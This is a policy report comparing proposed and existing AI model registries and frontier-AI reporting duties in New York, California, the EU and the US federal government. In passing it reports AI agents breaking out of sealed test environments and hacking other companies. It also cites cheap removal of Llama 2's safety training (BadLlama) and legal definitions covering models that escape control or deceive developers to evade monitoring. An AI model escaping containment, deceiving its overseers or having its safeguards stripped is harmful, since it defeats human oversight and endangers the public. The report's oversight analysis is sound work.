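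Such models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how this undermined the assumptions behind compute thresholds. When lawmakers first proposed the thresholds, experts thought that about 99% of training compute went into the initial stage of predicting text. By 2025, industry observers estimated that later training used 10 to 20%. OpenAI's small o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding in 2024, yet Epoch AI thinks it probably took less than 10^25 operations to train.

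Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to count, because the model generates large amounts of text and its trainers may use only the best of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the computation used to generate this text should count, and how to treat failed training runs. The European Commission has since answered some of these questions. If a developer generates 100 samples that are not publicly accessible and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. It does not have to count failed experiments whose results it discards, or the training of a separate model that scores the answers.

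In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The European Commission does not require the developer to count the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose Birch generates 10^12 of the tokens on which Hazel trains, and the developer keeps them private. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 10^24 operations and brings Hazel's total to 4.6 × 10^24. That is less than half the European threshold, even though some of Hazel's ability comes from a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. Counting Birch's training as well would put Hazel above both thresholds, but it would do the same to every small model trained on a little of a large model's output.

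The training compute listed in a model's entry doesn't include the computation used to run the model. A reasoning model usually does better when it has longer to work on a problem, and a customer can run hundreds of copies together on parts of one task. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A registry could ask developers to state how much computation they allowed in each test, because a model that fails to write working malware in one minute may succeed in ten hours.

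Compute thresholds are still useful for finding the largest new training runs in advance, but they are much less reliable for deciding that a model below the threshold can be ignored.

### Objections to a model registry

Developers worry that a registry could expose their trade secrets, and security experts worry that it would be a target for hackers. Both concerns are reasonable. In 2015, hackers based in China took 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office. McKernon and colleagues propose leaving out the most sensitive facts, such as the location of data centres and the exact design of a model, and restricting access to approved officials.

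Yet some of what they would collect is also on their own list of hazardous information, including test results that could show someone how to misuse a model. Hackers who stole the whole registry would have every frontier developer's record of successful attacks on its safeguards. A registrar could reduce this risk by storing only summaries and reading the details at the developer's offices, though this would make it harder for officials to compare companies.

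Open-weight models raise a different problem, because suspending a model cannot stop people from running copies privately. Hadfield argued that these models fell outside the definition of a frontier model because they were considerably smaller than GPT-4. This was already doubtful in terms of compute, since Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above its estimate for GPT-4.

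Registration before release gives officials a last chance to read the test results while the developer still controls the model. It cannot stop the release unless the registrar can also refuse registration. After release, the duty to check would still apply to businesses that host the model or sell services built on it.

Someone may also modify an open model and make it more dangerous. In Europe, according to the law firm Freshfields, a company that modifies a model takes on the duties of a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Birch, that threshold would be 4 × 10^25 operations. People can remove a model's safeguards with far less compute, so a rule based on compute would miss such a change. McKernon and colleagues cite BadLlama, whose makers cheaply removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2.

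Neither registry would cover models that a developer uses only in-house. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a powerful model used to trade on financial markets. A developer might also use one to build its next models or to watch for intruders on its own network, where a hidden fault could spread to everything else. McKernon and colleagues reply that following models through development would need far more staff and cooperation. This is a good reason to begin with public releases, but doing so would leave the government uninformed about what may be the most capable models in existence.

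The burden on small firms depends on the threshold. Few start-ups can afford to train a model like Birch today, and Hadfield argues that a well-run developer should already know everything she wants it to disclose. But as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will reach smaller companies. California's legislature faced this problem in 2024 with SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed. Lawmakers amended it to cover only models that also cost at least $100 million in compute to train. The buyers' duty would fall on many more firms than the registration duty, but for most of them it would mean searching the registry or adding a clause to a contract.

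Critics also fear that registration will turn into licensing. McKernon and colleagues insist that their registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also list measures a government could later build on it, including licences, compulsory off-switches and restricted access to the most powerful models. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly likewise call registration a foundational step where policymakers see a need for licensing. So the critics are right that a registry could lead towards licensing. Advocates answer that each further step would need its own law, and that lawmakers would have better evidence by then.

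A registrar might also turn registration into licensing without any new law, by repeatedly rejecting an entry as incomplete while the developer waits to release its model. A statute could prevent this by setting a deadline for the registrar's decision and listing the only grounds for refusal.

### Registering the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing regulation on the company. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. They write about regulation in general, but most of their argument also applies to registries.

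They first argue that compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's dangerous abilities. Lawmakers could require direct tests for those abilities instead, but a developer could then avoid regulation by not looking for them. They also argue that companies change more slowly than models, and that generalist officials can follow a company's spending more easily than its training techniques. By their count, only five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

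Some risks also aren't specific to any one model. A spy could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage the systems that monitor for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. American law therefore regulates banks largely as institutions and drugs largely as products.

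Starting from the company also removes the need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software, so any definition, including the 20% rule, will sometimes give odd results. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have each company report at regular intervals on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in everything it is training, storing or deploying, including models used only in-house. The company would also report between those dates, before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious new risk.

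A company might try to stay under the limit by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and there are so few frontier companies that a split would be easy to notice. Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to cheap models from small developers. They think frontier companies would still need special rules then, but say they have no very good answer for other developers.

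A registry that listed only developers would be short and stable, and would gain information about in-house models. But it would make the buyers' duty much less effective, because a bank could confirm that Northfield was registered but not that Alder was. If Alder proved dangerous, the registrar would have to suspend Northfield as a whole, which officials might hesitate to do because it would also cut off customers of Northfield's harmless models.

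A registry could combine the two by using spending to decide which companies must register, then having each company list the models it offers to others. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a similar approach for documents that describe how a model should behave, letting the developer group its models as it likes provided that an up-to-date document covers each one. If each listed model had an identifier, buyers could check that model and the registrar could suspend it without suspending the company's other models. A small company with a specialised biology model would still be outside the registry, because training such a model can cost far less than $1 billion. To include that company, lawmakers would need a second trigger based on the model, such as the 10^23 threshold for high-risk fields.

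## What must frontier developers already file with governments?

From January 1, 2027, New York will require the largest frontier developers to register with the state. California requires the same companies to publish safety documents and send reports to its Office of Emergency Services, but keeps no register of them. The EU requires developers to notify it about each of the most powerful models. The US federal government began collecting reports under President Biden and stopped under President Trump. Since June 2026, it has relied on voluntary access to new models and on its power over exports.

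### The federal reporting duty of 2023

Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies that were using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, or planned to, had to report to the Commerce Department. Their reports had to cover training plans, safety test results, who held each model's weights and how the company protected the weights. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

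The order left the timetable to the department. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed one in a draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter any training run above the threshold that they planned for the next six months. A company that reported one would have had 30 days to answer the questions the bureau then sent. It would also have had to keep reporting for seven more quarters, even if only to confirm that it had no further plans. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds.

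This would have given officials something close to a confidential registry, with a known group of companies and regular updates, but buyers could not have consulted it. Officials would also have learned about a model before training began, which is earlier than McKernon and colleagues propose.

The bureau had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The duty rested on an executive order, so a new president could end it on his first day in office. The state duties that followed are in statutes, which only a legislature or a court can undo.

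### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. In her memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

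The amendments replaced the whole text. The new version drops the 2025 version's ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cuts the largest penalties to a tenth of their former size, as Morrison Foerster point out. New York can still fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, but the act gives officials no power to stop a release.

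Under the amended act, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a model above the 10^26 threshold. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenues, counting its affiliates, were more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to register. Universities in the state are exempt for academic research.

The revenue test exempts small firms, but it also exempts a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and has almost no revenue. Such a company could train one of the world's most capable models without registering. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, which is based on research spending, would cover it.

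#### The disclosure statement

New York requires large frontier developers to register under section 1428 of its General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the cost of oversight.

The statement must give:

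- the company's name and every name under which it does business
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York
- its main owners
- three people whom officials can contact, the first of whom must answer government inquiries

A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50% or more, so most publicly traded developers would have no owners to list.

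Suppose Northfield, the fictional developer of Alder, is a private company that earned $2 billion last year and sells Alder to banks in Manhattan. New York would require Northfield to name its investors, but not to name Alder, state how much compute it used or mention the test in which Alder helped to write malicious software. New York's list covers only part of the first of the eleven groups of fields that McKernon and colleagues recommend.

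A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or "ownership of the frontier model" passes to someone else. The ownership trigger is odd because none of the required information identifies a model. Officials would need at least a list of each company's models to notice that one had a new owner.

The registrar is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services. It must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The statute leaves unclear whether the public will also see who owns them.

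Registered developers pay for DIGIT's work in "pro rata shares", though the statute does not specify the amount or how the department should divide it. With so few companies paying, each could owe a substantial sum.

#### Penalties for not registering

After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected, plus any unpaid share of the costs. A year's delay would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that must register.

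Chip Dispatch's news report *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) linked registration to much larger fines of $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat offences. Those are the maximum penalties the state's attorney general can seek in court when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, hides an incident, makes certain false statements or breaks its own framework.

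A disclosure statement is arguably such a document, and Wiley's lawyers read the act that way in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The wording supports their reading, because the daily penalty comes "in addition to any other penalty" under the act. But Morrison Foerster describes the daily penalty separately, and no court has decided the question. The daily penalty's scope could also be disputed, because it applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term missing from the definitions in the New York State Senate's published bill text.

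For a company of this size, the embarrassment of failing to register may matter more than the daily fine. So few developers qualify that journalists could notice if one were missing from DIGIT's list.

#### Reports on incidents and in-house models

DIGIT gets information about danger from separate reports, which the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) sets out. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer can ask for a different schedule, but DIGIT has to agree.

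The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

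These summaries partly answer the objection that registries miss models a developer never releases. But the act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If Northfield built Alder's successor in California and used it only there, New York would not be entitled to a summary about it.

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of confirming it or learning enough to reasonably believe it happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The attorney general's penalties apply only to large developers, so the act sets no fine for a smaller company that fails to report.

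The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The other two kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

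*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) mentions several recent cases in which AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Because the definition depends mostly on physical injury, a developer could plausibly conclude that such an escape was not reportable. A foreign spy could also copy a frontier model's weights without the developer having to tell New York.

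DIGIT must restrict the internal-use summaries to authorised staff. It may share them and the incident reports with other government bodies, including the attorney general. The public cannot obtain either through a public-records request, but the section on disclosure statements contains no such exemption. From 2028, DIGIT will publish anonymised information about incidents each year. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

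DIGIT may also let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the 72-hour rule if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent. The law firm Davis Polk noted after the amendments that no such federal rule existed. The White House task force has since issued its October 2026 instruction on security incidents, and DIGIT would have to judge whether that instruction is strict enough.

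#### Is it a developer registry?

The act effectively creates a developer registry. Large developers must be known to the state before they can lawfully operate there, which is Hadfield's definition of registration. They must keep their entries current, and the public can see who has filed. The statute calls the document a "disclosure statement", but it also refers once to "the time of registration".

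New York bars a company from operating without filing, but this is not a licensing scheme. Section 1428 gives DIGIT no grounds to reject a complete statement and no power to suspend one because a model turns out to be dangerous. Customers don't have to check the list either, and Hadfield's off-switch depends on buyers having that duty.

DIGIT could make the registry more informative without a new statute. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) also lets the office consider requiring developers to submit their safety frameworks and further information after an incident. If DIGIT asked for a list of models with their training compute and test summaries, New York would have a basic model registry. A developer might object that lawmakers had limited the statement to names, addresses, owners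 and contacts.

DIGIT appointed its first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, in September 2026. It opened the registration portal on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit was still hiring, so it is too early to say how closely anyone will check the entries.

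A federal challenge could also interrupt the scheme. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. A White House official told Spangler that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation. Hochul's amendments reduced the conflict between New York and California, but they did not remove the objection to any state regulation of frontier AI.

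### California's SB 53

California's law took effect a year before New York's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk, but it has no disclosure statement, registration fee or public list of developers.

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights and when it brings in outside assessors. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses, restrictions on use, a summary of the risk assessments and their results, and how much outsiders took part. A smaller frontier developer has to publish only the basic facts about the model. Developers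 may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

New York copied these publication duties almost word for word, so in both states the public can learn more about Alder from Northfield's website than from any government file. But each company publishes in its own place and format, and a researcher who wants to compare models has to collect the documents first.

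Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months. They can set another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing, whereas New York requires agreement. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The state also protects employees who report dangers, which the RAISE Act does not.

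Morrison Foerster observes that SB 53, unlike New York's RAISE Act, is not expressly limited to models with a connection to the state. SB 53 may therefore cover in-house models that the RAISE Act would not.

Without a register, the Office of Emergency Services has no official list of the companies that owe it a summary. If a company sends nothing, officials must work out whether it has no assessment to report, falls below a threshold or is ignoring the law. This is a small problem while frontier developers are few and well known. It would grow if many lesser-known companies crossed the threshold, as happened with the sponsors of clinical trials.

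The first public evidence about the reports should come from the office's annual account to the legislature of the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the first due date. Illinois has its own frontier law, SB 315, which starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch.

### Notification in the European Union

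The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the high-risk systems built on them. It imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk" (roughly, those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU). The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. Companies normally plan large training runs in advance, so they may have to give notice before training is complete. The developer of Birch, the fictional model that needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations, would know from its budget that Birch would meet the condition, so the Commission could hear about Birch months before any customer did.

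The provider can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, even if the model used less compute than the level that triggers a notice. Six months after a designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider.

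Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Developers do not have to register these models in the EU's public AI database, which is for high-risk systems. People often claim that they do, perhaps because the 2023 draft included a registration requirement, which the final act replaced with a notice to the Commission.

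The act does not require the list to include test results or a contact person, and customers have no duty to check it. A buyer who does not find a model on the list cannot tell from that alone whether the model is below the threshold, the provider persuaded the Commission to leave it off, or nobody sent a notice.

The Commission can get much more information by other routes. Providers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains most of the detail, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and, normally by release, a report on each model's risks and tests. The code also asks them to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days. Neither American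 state requires developers to report such a theft unless somebody is hurt.

The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2, 2026, the act has allowed it to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% would be $300 million, a hundred times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. The EU therefore has stronger powers over a model than New York, although New York's register is more conventional.

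### The American federal framework of June 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials would examine the model itself rather than a filed description of it. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic was able to restore them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events amount to licensing in practice.

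Export controls are a form of licensing, since they let the department require a permit before a company sends a technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national. A model that anyone can use over the internet reaches foreign nationals from its first day, and many AI companies also employ them. An export order can therefore make a model difficult to offer even to Americans.

Registration becomes licensing when officials can keep a model off the market on its merits, as they did in June. The argument for calling the framework voluntary is that the June order creates no duty to submit a model, OpenAI was responding to a request, and the government used export controls against particular models and lifted the restriction within three weeks. But a company that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days has good reason to treat the next request as an instruction.

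The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) goes further, stating in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI wants Congress to pass a different system, so it has an interest in describing the present one unfavourably. The claim is hard to check because officials were still withholding details of the testing framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

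An ordinary licensing statute would specify which models need approval, what evidence developers must submit, how long a decision may take and where to appeal. The voluntary framework gives outsiders none of this information, and no public record shows which models officials have examined. A bank that wanted to know whether the government had cleared a model would have to rely on the developer's word.

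### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no law requiring frontier developers to register, or to submit models before release, by early December 2026.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley have come closest to proposing a registry. Their 2023 outline for an AI law would have required developers of advanced general-purpose models to register with an independent body, which would also have licensed them. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would also have to hand over information on request, including code, training data and weights. Deploying a model without complying would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's daily rate.

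A bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed in the summer of 2026 would, according to Spangler, require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems after release. Unlike Hadfield's off-switch, this would work even if customers never checked a registry, but neither would affect private copies of an open-weight model.

The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has also released a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and a House Democrat has drafted a bill that would make it easier to sue developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

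ARI's blueprint is more detailed, though it is a proposal to Congress and not a bill. It would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file their safety frameworks with a federal regulator, which would publish them all in one catalogue, so the documents would no longer be scattered as they are under the state laws. Each company would also name an officer responsible for its framework. Every quarter it would report confidentially on how far it had automated its own AI research, and it would report any material change within four business days.

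ARI's plan goes well beyond registration. The regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks and examine whether companies met them. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development or use, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The Commerce Department took similar action in June 2026, but without publishing its grounds or involving a judge.

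A company that met the federal requirements would also satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement. New York could keep its registry if it required more than the federal rules do. The White House has argued for overriding state laws more broadly, and this disagreement may matter more to the future of New York's registry than the details of any bill. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

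### The duties compared

| Duty | Who files | What and when | Who reads it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty of 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Companies training models above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 on mainly biological data; owners of very large clusters | Training plans, protection of weights and test results; quarterly under the proposed rule | Commerce Department | No longer in force |
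| New York disclosure statement (from January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Names, addresses, owners and contacts; before operating in the state, then every two years or after a material change | DIGIT; the public sees who has filed | $1,000 a day plus unpaid costs; possibly also up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York safety reports (from January 1, 2027) | All frontier developers for incidents; large ones for internal risks | Incidents within 72 hours; risk summaries every three months | DIGIT, which may share them with other authorities | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers only |
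| California SB 53 (in force) | All frontier developers for incidents; large ones for internal risks | Incidents within 15 days; risk summaries every three months; no registration | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU notification (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | Notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it | European Commission, which must publish a list of models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
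| US framework of June 2026 (voluntary) | Developers of the most capable models | Access to the model up to 30 days before release | Federal officials | None in the order; the government has separately used export controls |

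## How does the EU database of high-risk AI systems work?

The EU AI Act provides for a public database of AI systems used in sensitive areas, with one entry for each product. Article 71 makes the European Commission the registrar, Article 49 sets out who must register, and Annex VIII lists what they must enter. The Commission will not open the database until the second half of 2027 (Henning, 2026, *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*), so there are no compliance figures yet.

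### Who registers

Annex III of the act lists eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. It names particular uses within each area. The European Commission's *AI Act* includes the example of software that sorts CVs for recruiters.

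Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 49*, a provider must register itself and any system listed in Annex III before putting the system on the market or into service. High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as a surgical robot, stays out of the database unless Annex III also lists its use. Most AI falls into neither group. When the Commission drafted the act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the act.

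Public authorities must register as deployers. A benefits office that wants to use a listed system finds the provider's entry and adds a record of its own use. Private companies may register but don't have to, so a bank can score borrowers with a registered system without appearing in the database.

Under Article 26, a public authority that finds a provider has not registered a high-risk system may not use the system and must tell the provider or distributor. Hadfield proposes a similar duty for buyers of frontier models, but this one applies only to the public sector. Judging by the medical journals and the British land register, it should work well on providers that sell to governments. It gives providers whose customers are all private firms no incentive to register.

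### What they enter

The provider of a high-risk system fills in twelve fields and may add a web link, according to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*. The fields cover contact details, the product's name and purpose, the countries where it is available and whether it is still on sale. The provider also gives a "basic and concise description" of the data the system uses and how it operates. It uploads the instructions for use and a declaration of conformity, its own signed statement that the system meets the act's requirements. If an outside body has certified the system, the provider adds the certificate.

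Anyone will be able to read a system's instructions, which the act requires to state how accurate the system is, so McKernon and colleagues are a little harsh in calling these entries a contact directory. But Annex VIII has no field for the general-purpose model a product runs on. If officials discovered a dangerous fault in a widely used model, they could not search the database for the hiring tools and credit scorers built on it.

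A public deployer enters its name, a link to the provider's entry and a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment, which examines how the system could affect people's rights. If data protection law requires a separate assessment, the deployer summarises that too. This may be the most useful part of the database for outsiders, because it connects a product to an office that makes decisions about people.

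Providers and deployers must keep their entries up to date, though Annex VIII sets no deadline. Before filing, a provider will have to prove its identity using documents that vary by country, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database. It then completes an online form for each system. Article 49 does not require anyone to compare the form with the product before it goes on sale, so the Commission's registrar could begin with unchecked entries, much as Companies House did.

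### What the public will not see

Providers and deployers of systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control register in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Their entries are also shorter. Providers leave out the description of how the system operates, any certificate, the declaration of conformity and the instructions, and police forces leave out the summaries of their impact assessments.

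Police have reason to keep such details from the public, since a smuggler could use them to avoid detection. That doesn't justify including so little information in the authorities' own copy. A better argument for a short record is that it gives a hacker less to steal. The authorities can still demand documents from a provider under their other powers, but they have to know what to ask for.

Providers of AI safety components for critical infrastructure (road traffic, digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies) register with their national authorities instead of in the EU database. Article 49 covers this in one sentence, which does not specify what the national registers must contain or who may read them, so the rules could differ in each of the 27 member states.

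Companies that test high-risk systems in real-world conditions also register the tests, and the public can read those entries only if the company agrees.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system can appear in Annex III and still not count as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, provided that it meets at least one of four conditions. The system must:

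- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already done
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare the ground for an assessment that falls within a listed use

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's work performance, health or behaviour.

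The provider applies this test to its own product. It must write down its assessment before the product goes on sale and show it to the authorities if they ask, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. A provider has a lot to gain from deciding that its system is exempt, because it then avoids the duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

Under Article 49(2), a provider that claims the exemption must still register itself and the system. Without this rule, the authorities could request an assessment only if they already suspected that the product existed.

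The conditions are open to interpretation, especially over what counts as preparation. The Commission published draft guidelines on May 19, 2026, after missing a February deadline, according to Duball in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, notes that the guidelines include examples of systems that should and should not qualify.

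### The dispute over Article 49(2)

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed deleting the duty to register exempt systems. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to reduce the cost of complying with the act. Providers would still have written their assessments but would have kept them in their own files.

The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a presentation to representatives of the member states in January, defended the change as "proportionate and balanced" and pointed out that the conditions for the exemption would stay the same. It added that companies with exempt systems would no longer risk being held accountable for failing to register them. That is true, but removing any duty also removes the risk of being held accountable for breaching it.

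The telecommunications associations Connect Europe and GSMA supported the deletion, according to Niestadt (2026) in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament. The EU's data protection authorities, the consumer organisation BEUC and a committee representing European doctors opposed it. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, backed most of the package but thought that a provider's decision to call its system exempt should not remain purely internal.

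In February, 60 civil society organisations, public bodies and individuals wrote to EU lawmakers. The digital rights network EDRi, which signed the letter, set out their case in *AI Omnibus* (2026). The signatories argued that the deletion would push the act towards self-regulation, because developers of potentially harmful systems could avoid being seen by regulators. They also cited the Commission's own estimate that a company would save about €100.

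The Commission's totals also suggest that ending registration would have saved little. Niestadt reports that the Commission expected all the changes to the AI Act to save up to €429.5 million a year. Three of them, on staff training in AI, later start dates and relief for medium-sized companies, account for up to €429.25 million. If those figures are complete, ending registration and making all the other changes would have saved about €250,000 a year across the EU.

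The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, also wanted providers to register in every case, according to heise online's *Omnibus AI Act*. Negotiators for the Council and Parliament agreed on May 7, 2026 to keep the duty to register. Parliament approved the deal in June by 423 votes to 57, according to Digital Policy Alert, and it became law on July 27 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

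The Commission did get a shorter registration form for exempt systems. The regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deletes points 7 and 9 from Section B of Annex VIII. Point 7 required providers to summarise briefly why they considered their system not to be high-risk, and point 9 required them to list the member states where it was available.

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* contains the official reasons. Lawmakers wrote that registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but that its content should be simpler and more proportionate. The change must save providers very little work, because a provider has to write the full assessment anyway, could summarise it in minutes, and knows where it sells its product. Some providers may also have wanted point 7 removed because a rejected applicant's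 lawyer could have quoted the published reasons in court.

An exempt system's entry now compares with the others as follows.

| Information | High-risk system | System with a claimed exemption | High-risk police or border system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's contact details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Product name, purpose and status | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data used and how the system operates | Yes | No | No |
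| Countries where it is available | Yes | Deleted in 2026 | Yes |
| Certificate, if an outside body issued one | Yes | No | No |
| Declaration of conformity and instructions | Yes | No | No |
| Condition that the provider relies on | Not applicable | Yes | Not applicable |
| Summary of the grounds for the exemption | Not applicable | Deleted in 2026 | Not applicable |
| Who can read the entry | Everyone | Everyone | Commission and certain national authorities |

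Entries for police or border systems with a claimed exemption contain the least information. They go in the secure section, where the provider does not have to state which condition it relies on for the exemption. Article 49 still requires such providers to complete point 9, which no longer exists.

### When the duty to register begins

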